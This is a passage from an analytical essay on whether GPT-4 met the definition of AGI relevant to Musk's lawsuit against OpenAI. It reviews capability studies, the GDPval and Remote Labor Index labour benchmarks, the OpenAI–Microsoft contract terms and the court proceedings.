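Sébastien Bubeck and his Microsoft colleagues, whose paper Musk's lawyers quoted, did not know what was in GPT-4's training data, so they assumed that it might include every existing benchmark. They relied mainly on new prompts that were unlikely to be in the data. For example, they asked an early version of GPT-4 to prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams with code. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises the paper as showing that GPT-4 could solve novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law.

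Bubeck's team called their approach subjective and informal. They found that GPT-4 made arithmetic mistakes, invented facts and did poorly on tasks that required planning. They suggested that a fuller version of AGI might need a new method beyond predicting the next word.

New prompts are better evidence of generality than exams because they reduce the risk of contamination. But the Microsoft researchers chose the examples themselves, mostly without a human comparison. Wu and colleagues later ran a more systematic drawing test. Human judges accepted 86% of GPT-4's drawings of ordinary objects, but only about half when it was told to draw the object upside down or on its side. The Microsoft paper is therefore good evidence that GPT-4's abilities were unusually broad, but weaker evidence of how reliable they were. Musk's complaint cites the paper alongside exam scores, even though the researchers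 had looked for an alternative to standard tests.

### A test of ten human abilities

If abilities don't go together in a machine as they do in people, researchers can test each one separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It adapts human tests of ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on about a century of test data. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

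| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 got two-thirds of its points from knowledge, language and mathematics, which are also what written exams mostly test. It got no points for remembering new information between conversations, an ability that examiners take for granted in people.

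Some of the zeros look too harsh. Hendrycks and colleagues state that GPT-4 could not perceive images, but OpenAI describes a model that accepts images and reports its exam results with and without them. They may be describing different versions, since the public at first had access only to text. Full marks for visual processing would raise GPT-4's total only to 37. The zero for reasoning, which includes deduction, is hard to reconcile with GPT-4's score of 82.7% on Wu's altered logic problems.

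The total also depends on choices about scoring. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that a single total can hide a severe weakness, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a stricter calculation that penalises uneven abilities and reduces GPT-5's score to about 24%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the method with a precise human standard, but notes that the weights and the adaptation of the tests were discretionary.

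The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* objects that the test assumes a mind organised like a human one. The test rules out external memory tools but allows GPT-5 to write out its reasoning, although both could be seen as ways to work around a weakness. This is a fair criticism of the claim that every AGI must score 100, but it is a weaker defence of GPT-4, which scored low in many areas.

Sühr's objection to human tests also applies here, and Olawale Salaudeen is an author of both papers. Testing ten abilities separately avoids having to infer some abilities from a good result in another, but it doesn't prove that each test measures the same thing in a model as in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues also say they are measuring human-level cognition, not economic value. Their result is strong evidence against calling GPT-4 an AGI in the sense of a humanlike mind, but it doesn't directly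 show whether GPT-4 meets OpenAI's charter definition.

### The case that AGI is already here

Other researchers think such standards are too strict. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, a former research director there, argued in the magazine Noema in October 2023 that the leading language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They wrote that earlier AI systems each did one kind of task, whereas these models could discuss almost any topic, work in many languages and follow instructions for tasks they hadn't been trained to do. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was far worse than later ones but was already a general-purpose machine. On this view, GPT-4's mistakes are those of an early AGI.

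In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Nature, 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues make a similar case about newer models. They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They argue that we judge whether other people understand from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and that we should judge machines the same way. In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they reply to several standard objections. They say that people also have false memories and assert them confidently, that a chess master who needed ten years to learn the game is as good as one who needed one, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.

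Neither argument depends on GPT-4's exam scores. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig relied on the range of things the models could do, which anyone could see by using them. Chen and colleagues use test results, but only as part of a larger body of evidence, and they say that no single test is decisive. Johnson, who summarised their argument for the University of California, lists three levels of evidence. GPT-4 could meet the lowest, which requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and GPT-4's results there were mixed. According to OpenAI, it scored in the top 1% on a semifinal exam of the US biology olympiad but did no better than guessing on the AMC 10 mathematics contest. The argument is therefore much stronger for the models of 2026 than for the one in Musk's complaint.

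The philosopher Tim Maudlin disputed the comparison with people in a comment on Daily Nous. He argued that a large enough look-up table could in principle give all the right answers without being intelligent, so it matters how a system produces them. When we know that a candidate is human and isn't cheating, we have good reason to think that the answers came from something like our own thinking, but we don't have that reason for a computer. This explains well why an exam pass is stronger evidence about a person, though it doesn't show that language models work like look-up tables. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, goes further and asks for behaviour that a system's known mechanism cannot fully explain. That standard seems too strict, because it would exclude any machine whose workings people fully understood, however capable.

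Chen and colleagues accept that current language models do not form independent goals or act unprompted, but they argue that intelligence doesn't require either. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. They may be right about intelligence, but their concession matters for Musk's case because OpenAI's charter reserves the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems", which excludes a system that acts only when prompted.

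## Whether GPT-4 met the license's own test

Under the license as Musk's lawyers described it, GPT-4 counted as AGI only if it met the charter definition and OpenAI's board said so. The charter's standard concerns paid work, which no exam measures directly. In 2025 two research teams published tests based on professionals' work. Neither team tested GPT-4, but one tested the closely related GPT-4o.

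### Office work judged by experts

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe a test they developed at OpenAI. They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total earnings, provided at least 60% of the tasks were digital. This gave them 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work.

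Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a human expert's finished product. The work takes an expert seven hours on average. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a spreadsheet quote for a client.

OpenAI based its results on 220 of the tasks. Experts in the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled human and AI products, which took more than an hour per comparison. Each model tried each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its product won or tied. The experts could sometimes guess which product came from a machine, since xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. They agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

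Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, did best in the first round, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with human work. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scored 12.4% according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* and 13.7% according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. On either figure, the experts preferred the human work about six times out of seven.

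GPT-4 would probably have done no better. It was 14 months older than GPT-4o, and OpenAI gave its models web search and a tool for running code, which GPT-4 lacked at release. GPT-4 would have needed almost four times GPT-4o's score to match the experts even half the time. This evidence is indirect but much closer to the charter's question than a bar exam score.

GPT-4o's work was compared with that of accomplished professionals, and an average worker would presumably lose many of these comparisons too. The charter doesn't specify which humans a system has to outperform. If it means ordinary workers, GPT-4o was closer to the standard than its score suggests, though probably still a long way off.

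Scores rose quickly after that. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score in February 2026, at 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July, reports results from a different version of the test, which Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, adapted from OpenAI's tasks. This version gives models Elo ratings, as in chess. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 1,748 and GPT-5.5 about 1,494, so the newer model was clearly better. But Brand and Burnham explain that Artificial Analysis uses an AI judge to compare models only with one another, so its ratings can't be converted into a success rate against people.

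GDPval also excludes manual labor and tasks that depend on communication between people, proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge. Workers in its 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total, well under half of all US wages. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

### Complete freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the training-data company Scale AI, gave AI a harder test. They assembled 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them for clients on the freelancing platform Upwork. One project is to make a 3D model and five animations of a pair of earbuds from photographs, and another is to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments. Half of the projects took the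 freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633.

An AI agent, a model that can use software to carry out a series of steps, receives the client's brief and the input files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

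Manus, the best agent in the first round, had an automation rate of 2.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had a rate of 1.7%. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720, out of a total of nearly $144,000. The evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions, missing or incomplete parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client asked for eight minutes. The agents did better at editing audio, designing logos, writing reports and programming interactive charts.

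Mazeika and colleagues did not test any model from GPT-4's generation. The lowest scorer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out two years after GPT-4 and completed 0.8% of the projects. GPT-4 could produce only text, so it could not have made most of the required files without other software. It would almost certainly have scored close to zero.

Later agents have improved on those results but still fail at most projects. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported automation rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The highest earlier score was 4.2%.

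Some of the increase came from giving the agents more time and better tools. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little suitable software, while the newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their drafts. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is better evidence of progress in the models themselves, because both ran in the same software. However, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50, to allow for Fable 5's higher prices.

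The new results also show why human judges are still needed. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. The researchers' automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did. It ranked the models in roughly the right order but greatly overestimated how much they could do.

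The Remote Labor Index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It excludes jobs that involve physical labor, teamwork or client contact, as well as work that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, including back-end programming (the parts of a website that users don't see). Current models are good at programming, so a broader sample might well have produced higher scores. A rate of 15.8% therefore does not mean that AI can do 15.8% of all remote work.

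### Why the two tests disagree

The same model can look nearly as good as an expert on GDPval and almost useless on the Remote Labor Index:

| Model | GDPval (wins or ties) | Remote Labor Index (automation rate) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.4% or 13.7% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The GPT-5 score on GDPval comes from TechRadar, and the GPT-5.2 score on the Remote Labor Index comes from Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The settings differed (GPT-5.2, for example, ran with a higher level of reasoning on GDPval), but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

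Most of the gap probably comes from the kind of work. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, usually delivered as text, spreadsheets or slides. The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of design, video, audio and 3D work, which is much harder for language models. Its projects also have many parts, and a client might reject a whole project because of one corrupted file.

Brand and Burnham also point to the length of the freelance projects, which take about four times as long on average as GDPval's tasks. That explanation now looks weaker, because the Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. The agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long programming jobs in minutes.

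Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* suggests another reason, which is that GDPval's instructions are unusually detailed, while real clients leave out details. This may be partly right, since OpenAI's experts wrote their tasks for a test and most of the freelance briefs came from real jobs. But Mazeika's team checked that each brief and its files contained enough information to finish the project, so the difference is smaller than it sounds.

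GDPval covers many more occupations than the Remote Labor Index, so it comes closer to the charter's "most economically valuable work." The Remote Labor Index is a better test of "highly autonomous" because an agent must complete a whole project to a standard a client would pay for. But someone else has already found the client, agreed on the job and collected the files. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when the instructions gave them less context. Brand and Burnham expect that even AI with top scores on both tests would change how people work, with more delegating and checking, rather than automate whole professions.

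There is a serious case that newer models meet one part of the charter definition. By February 2026, the best model produced better work than experts on most of GDPval's tasks. There is no similar case for GPT-4. A later model in the GPT-4 family lost most of its comparisons with experts, and GPT-4 itself could do little without a person to prompt it and act on its answers.

Later AI has also met one of the standards in Jason Kwon's memo to OpenAI's staff, that an AGI should devise novel solutions to longstanding challenges. OpenAI reported in April 2026 that an internal version of GPT-5.5 had found a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network must be to guarantee some kind of order in it. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the proof. But Kwon was writing about GPT-4, which had not produced any such solution.

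### Who decides, and by what definition

OpenAI's board never declared GPT-4 to be AGI. Musk's lawyers may also have been relying on the wrong definition. In December 2024, The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under the agreement, as quoted by Willison, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to. According to documents OpenAI had given investors, those profits came to about $100 billion.

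If that report is right, the companies had probably stopped using the charter definition for their contract before Musk sued. His lawyers could hardly have known this, because the agreement was secret. But the change would make the exam scores irrelevant to the license, since passing the bar exam is almost no evidence that a model can earn $100 billion. The $100 billion definition is also a strange measure of intelligence. Earnings depend on sales and competitors' prices, so a fairly limited system could meet the definition while a brilliant one failed. It makes more sense as a way to ensure that investors got their money before Microsoft lost its rights.

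In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until the panel verified AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. The announcement also extended Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. These changes largely removed the exclusion on which Musk had based his argument.

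The panel protected Microsoft more than it addressed Musk's fear that a compliant board would never declare AGI. Since the panel would act only after OpenAI declared AGI, it could stop OpenAI from doing so too early but could not force it to make a declaration.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April they announced new terms. Microsoft's license would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

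Willison took that last phrase to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and notes that The Verge had reached the same conclusion. The companies did not say this in the passages he quotes, but the inference is reasonable. AGI could no longer end Microsoft's exclusive rights, because Microsoft no longer had any, and it could no longer affect the payments. But the phrase applies only to the payments, and those passages do not mention the earlier terms on research methods.

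The publicly known versions of the arrangement have used the charter definition, a profit figure and a panel of experts, but not exam scores. The panel could have considered exam results, but the companies never announced what evidence it would use.

### The claim in court

Musk's state case ended before a judge considered any of this. OpenAI's lawyers denied in a March 2024 filing that the "Founding Agreement" existed, and in April they asked the court to dismiss the suit. Musk withdrew it in June, the day before a hearing on that request.

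On 5 August 2024 Musk sued again, in federal court in Northern California. The dispute increasingly concerned OpenAI's structure. In November he asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to stop OpenAI from converting from a nonprofit into a for-profit company. At a hearing in February 2025, she called his claim of irreparable harm a stretch.

In May 2025 Gonzalez Rogers dismissed some of Musk's claims, including breach of fiduciary duty, but allowed him to pursue fraud and unjust enrichment. A fraud claim depends on what the defendants told Musk and whether they meant it. Unjust enrichment depends on whether they unfairly kept a benefit he had given them. Musk could have won on either claim without showing that GPT-4 was AGI, and its 90th-percentile bar exam score would not have helped him prove either one.

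Jury selection began on 27 April 2026, the day OpenAI and Microsoft announced their new terms. Musk testified for three days. His lawyers planned to call Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, but the judge ruled that the risk of AI destroying humanity was outside the scope of the trial. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Musk had never told him Microsoft's investments in OpenAI broke any commitment.

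On 18 May the jury found for OpenAI and its executives because Musk had brought his claims after the statute of limitations expired. That finding did not depend on what GPT-4 could do, and neither the state nor the federal court ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI.
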